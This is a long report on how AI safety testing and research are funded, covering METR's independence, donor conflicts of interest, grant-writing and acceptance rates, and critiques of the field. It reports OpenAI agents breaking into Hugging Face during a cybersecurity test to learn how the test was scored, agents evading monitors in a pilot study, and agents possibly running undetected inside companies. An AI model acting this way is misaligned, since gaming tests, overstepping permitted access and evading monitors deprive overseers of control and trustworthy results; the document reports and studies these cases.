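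A fee like Apollo's is easy for outsiders to understand, and fees could let testing grow with the AI industry without waiting for donors. But a company that dislikes one report can decline to buy another. METR's rule avoids that problem but requires constant fundraising. The free credits seem less important than the cash. METR's largest publicly estimated use of them in 2026, about $400,000 for a single investigation, was less than 1 percent of its $71 million. METR could have afforded to pay for that much ordinary model use, but companies' internal models aren't for sale.

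### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. On 28 July METR proposed outside investigations of such incidents. It wanted companies to log agent misbehavior and let independent researchers investigate the most serious cases, or at least review the company's findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The following evening three outside investigators arrived at OpenAI.

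OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to conduct the investigation described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt worked under contract to METR, and Redwood is funded largely by Coefficient's grants. According to the report, OpenAI paid no fee but supplied $400,000 of credits, and the investigators spent six days on its premises over three visits.

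Three people received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, along with about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They couldn't read all this in the time available, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

The investigators were originally due to make a single two-day visit. In their first private report to OpenAI, they questioned how its staff had compiled the data, and OpenAI invited them back for two more days. After they noted in a second report that the records were incomplete, OpenAI brought them back again and gave them a fuller set. This is good evidence that OpenAI wanted them to understand what had happened.

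OpenAI still limited what the investigators could examine. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) points out that OpenAI defined the dates in scope. The terms excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its plans to fix the problem. The investigators could therefore explain how the agents behaved but not judge whether OpenAI had been careless before the breach or responded well to it, which may matter more to regulators.

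OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI let them publish 30. As a safeguard, METR stated at the front of the report whether OpenAI had withheld anything important to its conclusions. It said OpenAI had not, apart from cuts noted in the text. Readers have to trust METR on this, but a company that hid something important would risk METR saying so.

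METR and Redwood's findings differed from OpenAI's account of why the agents broke in. The Decoder had reported, from OpenAI's disclosure, that the agents did so to steal solutions to the test. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI also published its own report, partly informed by their work, but METR and Redwood did not see it before publication or check its claims.

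METR's staff write that they were "consciously aware" that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected some of their decisions during drafting, editing and negotiations over redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

Two other critics, both experts quoted by Common Dreams, noted that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the breach "did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent." They want a federal body that can demand documents and testimony and bring in specialists such as METR. This seems right for serious incidents. OpenAI deserves some credit for opening its records, but the next company may have more to hide and can refuse.

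### Relying on the companies for access

METR faced similar problems with a larger project earlier in 2026. It examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use AI agents internally, to find out whether the agents could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but couldn't yet make such an operation hard to stop.

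The four companies let METR use their most capable internal models and see private information about how they monitored those models. The companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report, an improvement on earlier agreements. METR sent them a draft a week before publication, but only as notice.

Each company could cut or anonymise private information about itself. Until it approved the use of that information, it could also leave the project without METR telling anyone, so readers of the report would not know if a fifth company had taken part and withdrawn. METR avoided drawing attention to comparisons between companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor very relevant. An editor with no stake in METR's relationship with the companies might have left out the same claims but pushed back harder on the redactions.

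METR depends on this cooperation for much of its output. At least ten of its 2026 publications up to 5 November required special access from a company, and six of those concerned Anthropic alone. If Anthropic stopped cooperating, METR would keep its donors' money but lose access to much of what it studies. A company that cooperates can still mislead testers. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it had to accept many of the company's answers in good faith, and it warned that its methods might not work against a developer trying to game the review.

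Anthropic can't threaten METR's budget, and more money lets METR hire better staff and survive the loss of any one donor. But more money won't solve this problem, because donations don't give METR the right to see unreleased models.

### Donors with shares in AI companies

Some of the people who pay for testing have also invested in Anthropic, a company that the testers examine. Tallinn led Anthropic's first major funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit now called Macroscopic, also took part. All four investors are connected to major AI safety funders.

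According to press reports, Moskovitz has since moved about $500 million of Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle. If so, he can't spend any gains on himself, but they would still increase the money available for his charitable work.

A donor with shares in Anthropic could gain if testers went easy on the company or were especially hard on its rivals. If he held $500 million of stock and a damaging report lowered its value by 1 percent, he would lose $5 million, about ten times the cost of the evaluation in the example above. A single report would rarely have that effect, but the sums are large enough to give outsiders reason to question the testers' independence.

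There is no public evidence that any of these donors has tried to influence a test, and METR has published security weaknesses it found at Anthropic. In the Hugging Face case, Redwood could have been inclined to judge OpenAI harshly, because Redwood's largest funder gets most of its money from an early investor in OpenAI's main rival. METR wanted to keep working with OpenAI, which could have made it more lenient. OpenAI knew who funded Redwood when it issued the invitation, so it would have had little basis for complaining of bias.

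I think the need for access is a more serious problem than the donors' interests. METR itself reports that concern for its relationships with companies affected its decisions, whereas the case against the donors is based on what they might gain.

### What the remedies would change

Coefficient Giving's October 2026 policy of donating its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation is meant to avoid new conflicts of this kind. According to Manifund, Coefficient expects to have invested hundreds of millions of dollars in such companies by the end of 2027, though the value of shares in young companies is uncertain.

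The policy prevents Coefficient from profiting directly when it funds work on AI rules that would affect these companies, but some financial interest remains. Good Ventures already gives heavily to the Against Malaria Foundation. In August 2026 it provided $212 million of a $276 million grant for bed nets, according to Coefficient Giving (2026). If the foundation later sold donated shares for $50 million more than expected, it might need $50 million less from Good Ventures, which could spend the difference elsewhere. Giving the shares to a charity that Coefficient would never otherwise fund would reduce this interest further.

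As Manifund describes it, the policy covers investments made by Coefficient and Good Ventures. It doesn't appear to cover shares that Moskovitz bought himself, and it doesn't apply to Tallinn's. Each major donor could easily publish his holdings in AI companies, which would let readers of test results judge the conflict of interest for themselves.

The Astralis Foundation, one of METR's supporters, refuses money from AI companies and their staff, and from governments and political parties active in AI policy. It also says that no single donor dominates its pooled fund. Refusing this money protects Astralis from pressure by an AI company, and a grantee can cite the rule when critics ask who funds its work.

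The rule does not cover outside investors with large holdings in Anthropic, because they are not employees. The Next Web argues that new money for AI safety will come from "the same handful of companies", whether founders, staff or the companies give it. That is an overstatement today, since most of Coefficient's money still comes from Facebook shares. But as AI fortunes grow, testers that refuse company and staff money will be turning down larger sums, and they may have to pay lower salaries or do fewer tests.

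SFF is trying to change who gets access by offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between frontier AI companies. One company's experts would help examine another under independent supervision, looking for security risks before a model's release, such as an agent escaping from its test environment. Tallinn will give at least $5 million, and another $5 million if other funders put in $10 million, which would bring the prize to $20 million.

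Experts from a rival company would know where to look and need less explanation than outsiders. But they would also learn commercial secrets, and two companies that inspect each other both have a reason to be lenient. The rigor of the inspections would depend much on the independent supervisors. The $20 million prize could cover a first inspection, but it is unlikely to persuade an unwilling company that spends billions on computing power to admit a competitor. Tallinn's investment in Anthropic also gives Anthropic's rivals a reason to ask who will judge the results.

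A legal duty to undergo independent audits would do more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders with deep and secure access to private information should rigorously verify companies' claims about safety and security. In the summer of 2026, six members of the US House of Representatives from both parties proposed a bill to require independent security audits of the most powerful models. The Department of Commerce would accredit the auditors (Office of Rep. Lieu, *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*).

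If the law required audits, companies could no longer withdraw silently, as METR had to let them do, but accreditation alone wouldn't make the auditors independent. If each company chose and paid its own auditor from an approved list, the auditors would still want to be hired again. The government could avoid this by assigning the auditors and charging companies a fee to cover the cost. Donors could then focus on funding new tests and checking the quality of the official audits.

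## How do applicants frame proposals to win grants?

A team that wants donors to pay for a new safety test has to persuade someone with hundreds of other proposals to read. Funders publish much of what they are looking for, so applicants can usually tell which aspect of a project to emphasise. This is a normal part of asking for money, but it becomes a problem when the description no longer fits the work.

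### What funders ask for

Coefficient Giving listed six main criteria for its AI governance call. In the first stage, its staff looked mostly at three: a plausible theory of change (the steps by which the work would reduce the risk), a record of running similar projects, and good strategic judgement. They examined the project's risks, cost-effectiveness and scale more closely in the full application.

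In its 2025 call for technical safety research, issued under its old name, Coefficient Giving asked applicants to start with a statement of just 300 words. Staff starred their eight favourites among the 21 research areas, including tests of the safeguards around untrustworthy AI systems. They warned that they would set a high bar for three others, including wholly new plans for aligning superintelligent AI. Staff could also ask applicants to connect their work to one of two worries: losing control of AI agents about as capable as people, or relying on safety methods that fail once AI becomes much more capable than that.

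Schmidt Sciences puts fit with its research agenda first and scientific quality second. Applicants also need a plausible argument that their work will reduce risks from the most advanced AI systems. According to *Schmidt Sciences- Science of Trustworthy AI*, a University at Albany notice to its researchers, the funder wants "a clear stand on a small number of questions" and doesn't want policy work, research on ethics alone or general uses of AI.

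Assessors for the Alignment Project judged proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. For its small grants, BlueDot Impact looks for work in progress, a specific cost that is holding it up, and a reason to believe the work matters. It has sometimes approached people and suggested they apply for funding for work they were already doing.

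The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) won't tell applicants their chances, but its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* requires nonprofits to have charity status or a host that has it. It also normally requires grantees to release whatever they produce as open source. Manifund's summary of Jaan Tallinn's published priorities includes liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches.

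Most of these funders keep the first step short.

| Programme | First submission | First reply |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, AI governance (closed) | a form that takes up to 1 hour | within 3 weeks |
| Coefficient, technical safety (closed) | 300 words | within 2 weeks |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | a 15-minute form | 5 days on average |
| BlueDot Seed Grants, for new projects | a 45-minute form | about 4 weeks |
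| GTR AI Safety Fund | 1 to 3 pages and a CV | within 21 days |

These times are the funders' own figures, and some are targets. Coefficient Giving's one-hour estimate assumed applicants already had a plan they were excited about. Those it invited to continue could expect to spend another two to six hours on the full proposal. Schmidt Sciences has only one stage, so applicants have to write a full proposal before they learn whether the funder is interested.

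### The parts of a proposal

A proposal usually begins with the risk. A good opening names a particular failure, such as an AI agent switching off the software that monitors it. "AI could be dangerous" is too broad to be much use, because any applicant could write it.

The **theory of change** then connects the work to that failure. Suppose a team wants to test how often agents evade their monitors. The test would show which monitors fail, AI companies would stop relying on those, and their staff would catch more harmful actions in time. The second step is the weak one because companies may ignore the result, so a good applicant addresses that risk, for instance by naming people at a company who have asked for the data. Coefficient Giving likes applicants to have a specific audience in mind for their research and to say which related questions they won't study.

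Some funders will accept a looser argument. The ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* states a preference for a concrete theory of change but allows for projects whose case is vaguer, if they seem good enough. (The fund is a small offshoot of the Long-Term Future Fund, and it now looks for its own grantees.)

Applicants also have to explain why their team should do the work. Earlier results are the best evidence, but a newcomer can offer a small pilot study, a well-defined plan or a named adviser who knows the subject. For AI governance research, Coefficient generally preferred people working with an established institution, though it was open to independent researchers.

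The next element of a proposal is **what would happen without the grant**. Rob Long's Manifund grant is a clear example, because he would otherwise have spent the time applying for jobs. A team that would do the work anyway with its existing money should say what else the grant would provide, such as a faster result or a larger sample.

**Budget tiers** show what the team would do with different amounts of funding. They are particularly useful to SFF's evaluators, who have to estimate the value of each additional dollar. If a proposal gives only a single figure, the funder has to guess what a smaller grant would buy.

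Finally, applicants address **possible harms**. A test of dangerous abilities could show people how to misuse a model, and a method for making agents more reliable could speed up the technology the funder is worried about. Coefficient Giving wants applicants to identify the large or likely risks and explain how they would respond. It doesn't expect a project to be free of risk or want a list of everything that might go wrong.

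### Why funders say no

Most rejected applicants never learn why. Coefficient gave no feedback on most first-stage applications to its governance call, and the now-closed Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave it only in some cases, though the LTFF's managers were unusually open about their reasons in general.

One former manager said she usually turned projects down because she didn't think they would do enough good even if they went well. Less often, she doubted that the applicant could carry them out. Some applicants had picked a question that didn't seem important to her, or a poor way of answering a good one. Others proposed work that didn't address the real bottleneck in the problem they wanted to solve. Another manager said the most common reason for rejection was irrelevance, and gave the example of a local recycling charity. Many such applicants seemed to be sending one proposal to every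 funder they could find.

*Select examples of adverse selection*, a post by a third LTFF manager, describes cases that looked better at first:

- An academic claimed to be opening a new line of research. A scientist in a neighbouring field told the manager that it was a common one.
- An application was full of buzzwords and had endorsements from people in the field. After reading it closely, the managers couldn't see how it differed from research that makes AI more capable.
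- An applicant with a promising idea had received an earlier grant, produced no results and offered no explanation.
- Another had produced results from an earlier grant, but they were mediocre. The manager thought this might be the commonest reason on the list.

In a few cases the problem was the applicant's conduct; for example, there was credible evidence of plagiarism or invented data. The manager altered details and merged some of the cases to protect people's identities, and chose them partly because they were interesting. The cases show what kinds of problem occur, but not how often. The manager also admits to having worried wrongly about one applicant whom another funder had already backed.

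Managers kept such judgements private because some of the information was confidential, writing it up took time, and a public rejection could make other funders turn the applicant down without looking for themselves. But keeping rejections private could also leave donors misinformed. According to the same post, several donors said they had funded a project quickly because they were confident the LTFF would fund it, when in some cases the LTFF had already said no.

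SFF's evaluators became harder to please as the field grew. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls struggling to find worthy applications when he first took part in 2021. There was more money than good places to put it, so an applicant mainly had to avoid giving evaluators a reason to refuse. He thought it helped to ask for a large sum, fit a familiar type of project, seem competent and know the right people, though he didn't approve of all this.

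*The Big Nonprofits Post* says that by 2024 SFF was receiving more than twice as many applications, and they were consistently better. In 2025 many good applicants were outgrowing what SFF could give them. An organisation that follows the 2021 advice and only avoids obvious faults will now compete with others that evaluators are enthusiastic about. Asking for a lot of money probably still helps if the applicant can show what the extra money would do.

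An applicant can also lose a grant after the evaluators have approved it. According to Manifund, SFF's organisers said in September 2026 that they had not gone ahead with some of the evaluators' choices. They did not want to support people who advocate violence, or work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. In October, SFF withdrew an already announced recommendation because of the researcher's public statements.

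### Applications close to the line

The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* describes nine applications, with fictionalised details, of the kind the fund's managers had narrowly accepted or rejected. One asked for $65,000 for three people to spend three months building a test of how far language models pursue goals. Another asked for $6,000 for a researcher with a full-time job to spend weekends replacing parts of a neural network with readable programs. The largest asked for $175,000 to fund three years of a doctorate on predicting how AI systems behave.

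The applicants all sound well qualified. They had published papers, advised governments or built up organisations, and several gave figures, such as a volunteer programme's growth from 20 people to more than 150. A strong CV was evidently not enough to put an application clearly above the funding threshold. One reader complained that the fund did not say which of the nine applications it had accepted, and asked whether requesting 10 to 25 percent less would have changed the outcome.

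Manifund's proposals are public, so applicants can see what they are competing with. On 1 November 2026, the Falcon Fund, a $500,000 programme on the site, listed 17 proposals, and donors had completed donations to three. The other 14 had not necessarily failed, since the fund has no deadline and new proposals had arrived the day before.

Successful requests on Manifund can be very different. Timaeus wanted money to launch an organisation, while Long needed only a few weeks' pay.

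Funders can disagree about the same applicant. In a comment on *Select examples of adverse selection*, a member of the Manifold team recalled that the forecasting site "looked pretty sketchy" when it first sought money. Two grant programmes turned it down, but a third, run by the blogger Scott Alexander, funded it. One rejection is therefore weak evidence that a project is bad, though several rejections from funders who have looked closely would be much stronger evidence.

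### Acceptance rates

A few funders have published enough to calculate how many applicants succeed.

| Round | Applications | Funded | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | nearly 300 | 37 | just over 12% |
| AI Safety Fund, latest grantees | over 100 | 11 | under 11% |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, first round | over 100 | 8 | under 8% |
| Alignment Project, first round | over 800 | 60 | under 7.5% |
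| grantmaking.ai, 2026 | 581 | 33 | 5.7% |

The Corrigibility Research Fund supports work on AI systems that accept correction. Manifund's grantmaking.ai project gave away $1 million from a single donor.

The competitions in the last two rows were very different, although the rows look similar. Alignment Project winners received about £450,000 on average, compared with $30,303 for grantmaking.ai winners. The Alignment Project drew applicants from 466 institutions in 42 countries and excluded individuals without an organisation.

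Success rates also depend on which applications one counts. grantmaking.ai screened out 143 of its 581 applications, and excluding those raises its success rate to 7.5 percent. The UK AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 proposals for the second stage of the Alignment Project, and 59 percent of those won funding.

Mowshowitz had more than 200 applications to consider in SFF's 2026 main round, which produced 115 grants. That suggests a success rate of up to 57 percent, which is high by comparison, but nearly all of those applicants had already won a Speculation Grant, and SFF has not said how many tried and failed to get one.

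A funder's acceptance rate may be low because it has little money, or because its form is so easy that many people apply with weak ideas, rather than because it is demanding. At grantmaking.ai, reviewers endorsed 91 applications in a round that funded 33. If all 33 were among those endorsed, 58 endorsed projects received nothing from that round.

Better statistics from funders would help applicants decide where to spend their time. In *David Kristoffersson's quick takes*, Kristoffersson, himself an applicant, accepts that AI safety funders can't give everyone individual feedback and asks them to share statistics instead. The most useful statistic would probably be the number of applications that fail at each stage, broken down by project type and main reason. A funder could publish that without identifying anyone.

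### One project, three funders

A nonprofit might request $150,000 to find out how often AI agents get around a monitor, a program that checks an agent's actions and blocks some of them. The team would write 30 short tasks, each with one version in which the monitor gets in the way of finishing the job and one in which it doesn't. Three closed models would each attempt every version ten times, for a total of 1,800 runs, and the team would repeat part of the study on open models.

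The costs are illustrative. Each run uses a million tokens at $10, and a GPU costs $2 an hour, as in the earlier examples.

| Item | Full project | Smaller version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Researcher, $10,000 a month for 8 or 4 months | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| Engineer, $600 a day for 30 or 15 days | $18,000 | $9,000 |
| Closed models, 1,800 or 600 runs | $18,000 | $6,000 |
| GPUs for open models, 4,000 hours or none | $8,000 | none |
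| People to check the marking, 100 or 50 hours at $80 | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Travel and publication | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Overhead | $13,000 | $6,000 |
| **Total** | **$150,000** | **$70,000** |

The smaller version has 15 tasks and two closed models. It could show whether the problem exists, but would provide less evidence about which models have it.

The team has run a pilot in which agents got past the monitor in 6 of 60 runs, or 10 percent. With so few runs, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 5 to 20 percent. The full project would give 300 runs for each model and version, which would narrow the range to about 7 to 14 percent if the rate stayed the same. Both ranges treat the runs as independent, but repeated attempts at one task tend to turn out alike, so the real uncertainty would be somewhat larger.

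The three versions below follow the terms of recent calls. The Alignment Project is closed, and Schmidt Sciences has no AI safety call open. The UK AI Security Institute said in February 2026 that the Alignment Project's next round would open in the summer, but its *The Alignment Project* page now describes a similar programme this year as unlikely.

| | Catastrophic-risk funder | Academic science programme | Government-led fund |
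|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | An agent that gets round its monitor could do serious harm before anyone notices | Nobody can yet predict when an agent will get round a monitor | Monitors have to work even when an agent tries to avoid them |
| Aim | AI companies learn which monitors not to rely on | The finding holds for new tasks and models | Operators can use the results to choose a monitor |
| Likely objection | Companies will ignore the result | Thirty tasks are too few to generalise from | The project finds a problem but doesn't fix it |
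| Support | $150,000 in cash | $150,000 in cash, with overhead capped | $124,000 in cash and $26,000 in credits |

#### The catastrophic-risk funder

Coefficient's technical call, now closed, would have suited this project, since grants started at $50,000 and tests of safeguards were among its starred topics. The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the LTFF, is open and typically gives $10,000 to $150,000. EA Funds, which runs it, expects a meaningful share of its best grants to go to projects it would not have known to ask for, so a project outside funders' listed topics may have a chance there.

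This version should spend most of its space on the theory of change. It also needs a serious paragraph about harm, because a public set of tasks could end up in training data and teach agents to avoid monitors. The team could keep half of the tasks private to protect both the public and the test, since a score isn't meaningful if the model has seen the tasks in training.

#### The academic programme

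For Schmidt Sciences, the team would start with the scientific question. It might predict that agents bypass the monitor more often the more it slows them down, and state in advance what result would disprove this. It could then test the prediction on tasks it had set aside. Ohio State's *Event Recap* (2026), which describes a seminar on these funders, lists one Schmidt award of $92,364, so a small project is possible. But grants in the interpretability call that closed in May started at $300,000.

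Overhead can be a bigger obstacle than wording. Schmidt Sciences caps it at 10 percent, as does the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025*. On the $137,000 of direct costs here, a university that normally adds 50 percent would charge $68,500, but the cap would allow about $13,700. Before applying, the researcher would need the university to accept the lower amount.

#### The government-led fund

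*The Alignment Project*, the government's notice of the call, asked how to stop AI systems from taking actions that endanger "our collective security", even when the systems attempt them. The monitoring project fits that question well. The fund also offered cloud and API credits, which could cover the $8,000 of GPU time and the $18,000 of model use and reduce the cash request to $124,000. Some of the companies behind the fund make the models the team would test, so the team should disclose any credits it takes from them.

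However, according to the notice, the fund is for projects that develop "mitigations", meaning ways to reduce the risk, and this project only measures it. The team could also build and test an improved monitor, which would add another 1,800 runs at $18,000 and perhaps two more months of salary at $20,000. The team should present that as a different project with its own budget. Promising a better monitor for the original $150,000 would be dishonest unless the team cut something else.

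To help with this kind of decision, the fund gave shortlisted applicants four weeks to work with a sponsor from the institute on their theory of change, plan and budget. That may help a newcomer more than anything they could learn from the call for proposals.

#### What has to stay the same

The team can change the order, vocabulary, background reading and form of payment across the three versions, but the experiment, the pilot result and the cost of the same work have to match. If the team tells academic reviewers that 6 runs out of 60 are "early evidence", it can't tell a worried donor that they prove agents are already escaping human control.

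Each application must also state the known risks, including the danger of publishing the tasks, even though academic reviewers may be less interested in that danger. The team should tell each funder about the other two applications and say what it would do if more than one succeeded. It could use the extra money to pay for the second monitor. Funders sometimes exchange information about applications, and Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) applicants agree that SFF may share their application with other funders.

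### Ordinary research with a safety label

AI safety funders want to attract researchers from other fields. In its call for technical proposals, Coefficient Giving encouraged people who had "barely thought about" its topics to apply. The first LTFF manager quoted above thought some of her best grants had paid for capable people to move into AI safety, and she did not expect them to have a track record in the field.

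A machine learning researcher who starts using the word "safety" in grant proposals may be doing what the funder hoped for. For example, someone who has studied why image classifiers fail on unfamiliar pictures could reasonably ask whether AI agents fail on unfamiliar tasks in ways that matter for safety. But the application is misleading if she plans to carry on with the image classifiers and has only rewritten the introduction.

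Universities encourage their staff to look at these calls. At the seminar in March 2026, Ohio State presented Schmidt's AI safety programmes alongside others on new kinds of computer hardware and the behaviour of materials. It also told faculty that colleagues had won more than $800,000 from Coefficient for work on subjects such as AI models colluding with the systems that monitor them. Nothing suggests that those researchers had relabelled their work, but some people who hear such a talk will be more interested in the money than in the subject.

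Funders catch relabelling mostly by asking people who know the field. The LTFF manager learned this way that a supposedly new line of research was common. Reading an applicant's earlier papers can also help. If the new proposal uses the same method, data and measure of success as the old work, the reviewer can ask what the applicant would do differently because of the safety aim. A researcher who has thought about this should be able to name an experiment that an ordinary machine learning grant would not have covered.

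Other funders can easily miss the results of these checks when a rejected applicant applies elsewhere. The LTFF manager writes that other funders or private donors later paid for many of the projects in the post. Some of these funders may have had good reasons, but they often didn't know about the earlier rejection.

There is little evidence of how common the practice is, and no funder has published a count. The post's case of buzzwords hiding capabilities research is the clearest published example, but its author changed details in some of the cases. Some cases are hard to classify because the same research can make a model both safer and more useful, and honest reviewers could disagree about which matters more.

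### "Safety", "security" and "trustworthy AI"

Funders have changed their own vocabulary too. The UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and Schmidt Sciences renamed its AI Safety Science programme the Science of Trustworthy AI. The programme's agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), compares the development of advanced AI to alchemy and calls for a scientific understanding of what makes AI systems trustworthy.

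The programmes' names have changed more than their subject. Schmidt Sciences wrote on the forum LessWrong that the first aim of its renamed programme is to "characterize and forecast misalignment". The British fund covers "safety and security risks from misaligned systems", which includes much of what people in the field have always called safety.

Using a funder's term is polite rather than deceptive, but applicants have to know what the funder means by it. Many researchers use "trustworthy AI" for work on fairness, privacy or explaining a model's decisions to its users. A proposal purely about the ethics of hiring software would fit that usage, but Schmidt Sciences would reject it.

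The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) Freedom Track has funded work that its name might not suggest. SFF described the track's aims as protecting free speech, individual liberties and the right of territories to govern themselves. Yet the track supplied almost all of SFF's 2025 money for MIRI, which wants to stop the race towards superhuman AI. Applicants in 2026 could flag their proposals for a track, but choosing the wrong one would not have disqualified them.

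The change in what funders write is easy to document, but it is much harder to establish whether applicants have changed their research to match or only their titles, since most proposals are private. Finding out would require comparing successful applications with the papers that came out of them, and no such comparison seems to exist for AI safety.

### Applications written by AI

AI has made it easy to produce a proposal that uses all the right words. Nearly 59 percent of people seeking grants now use AI tools at least occasionally, according to surveys cited by Granted AI, which sells such tools. The company also cites preliminary data on proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, the government's main funder of medical research. Proposals written with AI help won money more often, but scored lower on novelty and closely resembled earlier funded projects. These data are only suggestive,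 because they cover medical researchers rather than AI safety applicants, and applicants who use AI may differ in other ways from those who don't.

Coefficient Giving has not published how *Project Tailwind*'s filter for AI-generated submissions works or how often it is wrong. Software that detects AI writing can mistake plain or formulaic prose for a machine's, which would be hard on founders who write in a second language. A founder with a good idea and an AI-polished description might also never reach a human reader. The filter makes more sense for Tailwind than for most funders because Tailwind is looking for exceptional people to start institutions, and its talent scouts and reward for referrals give founders whom the filter rejects other ways to be considered.

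People who read calls for proposals also encounter AI writing. *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, a notice on an effective altruism website about one of Coefficient's own calls, ends with a statement that AI generated the text and a request to report inconsistencies.

Funders can judge AI-assisted applications better by talking to the applicant than by using an AI detector. For small grants under its technical call, Coefficient Giving planned a short video call before deciding, and BlueDot Impact may hold one for grants above $5,000. An applicant who used AI to tidy up her English can explain why she chose 30 tasks and what would change her mind, which is much harder for someone who had AI invent the project. Pilot data, working code and a referee who has seen the work are also harder to fake than a fluent theory of change, and funders will probably give them more weight as fluent writing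 becomes easier to produce.

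## Does donor money shape what counts as AI safety research?

Some critics argue that the donors who paid for AI safety research also determined what the term covers. In their account, a few rich people with similar views about the future funded work on AI that might escape human control, but not work on biased or intrusive systems already in use. The researchers they funded then became the experts whom journalists and governments consulted.

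In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for defining AI safety research broadly, as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This would include a study of racist hiring software. They find that people in the field often use a narrower definition, based on the catastrophes that future systems might cause. Most of the large donors also use the narrower definition.

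Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing about dangerous superhuman AI long before Open Philanthropy existed, when the Singularity Institute relied on small donations. Large donors later chose a set of questions that a few people were already asking and greatly expanded the research on them.

Donors also don't control how everyone else uses the term "AI safety". In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed peer-reviewed work and found a great deal of practical research on the faults of current systems. The claim that donors defined the field is therefore more plausible for the nonprofits that depend on their grants than for AI safety research as a whole.

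### A community of shared beliefs

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, is a qualitative study of those nonprofits and the people around them. An "epistemic culture" is a group's shared way of deciding what it knows. The paper traces how effective altruism, AI safety and the study of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) brought several communities together. It then examines four activities that spread their ideas: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

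Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another. A student might read about AI risk on a forum, follow a careers charity's advice to work on it, and cite forecasts by people who use the same forum. Later students might then read her paper. In their account, money matters because it keeps this cycle going, and donors don't have to tell anyone what to conclude. Open Philanthropy, for example, has funded both the careers charity 80,000 Hours and the nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong.

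Prizes are a cheap way to direct attention because many people work on the question and the donor pays only the winners. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund published its estimates of the danger from AI and offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could persuade it to change them substantially. The fund collapsed before it could pay out. Offering to pay people who disagreed with it is hard to square with enforcing a creed, though the fund still chose the question.

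The study describes one community in depth but doesn't compare it with similar ones, so it is hard to know which of these habits are unusual. Physicists, for example, also train their successors, cite their friends and compete for prizes. A description of the community also can't show what its members would have studied without the donors' money.

Ahmed goes further in a podcast interview, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency*. By the hosts' summary, she says that the field is sustained by urgency it creates itself and that much of it stems from American hostility to China. The first claim is less convincing now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, as they did in 2026. The second applies more to some Washington policy work than to the donors. Open Philanthropy warned in 2019 against single-mindedly pursuing a technological lead, and according to Manifund, the Astralis Foundation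 funds cooperation on AI safety in Asia, including China.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* is more balanced. It agrees that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual community outside the universities. This let them avoid academia's drawbacks, but perhaps they also gave up some of its strengths.

### Gebru and Torres on eugenics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to belong to the movement, attack the donors' worldview in their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The acronym covers seven related ideologies, including transhumanism (the hope of improving humans through technology), effective altruism and longtermism. According to a summary by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they trace the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any mental task, to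 twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that the eugenicists' prejudices survive in the movement to build AGI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power while their makers talk of "safety" and of benefiting humanity.

According to the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, engineers can test a system built for a specific use against the requirements of that use. AGI has no defined use, so by this argument nobody can properly test it for safety, and researchers should ask whether to build it at all.

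The history of a funder's ideas is a weak guide to whether a particular result is right. If a researcher finds that a model disables its monitor in 10 percent of runs, that history doesn't change the figure, though it could help explain why she was studying monitors instead of software used in hiring. The argument also groups MIRI, which wants to stop the race to superhuman AI, with people who want the opposite.

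The engineering argument is better, and many safety researchers would accept part of it. Testers such as METR test particular systems for specific abilities, such as hacking. They can find dangers this way, but they can't certify that a general-purpose system is safe in every use.

The donors' main defence is that they paid for neglected work. When Open Philanthropy made AI a priority in 2016, neither companies nor governments were paying much for research on the risk of losing control of AI. Since then, Britain and other countries have set up AI safety institutes, and more than 800 teams have applied to the British-led Alignment Project.

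Donors helped bring about this success, so it is not entirely independent evidence. Open Philanthropy, for instance, supplied a quarter of the money for the US National Science Foundation's AI safety programme. OpenAI called in Redwood Research and METR after its agents attacked Hugging Face, which is better evidence because OpenAI had little reason to flatter Redwood's donors.

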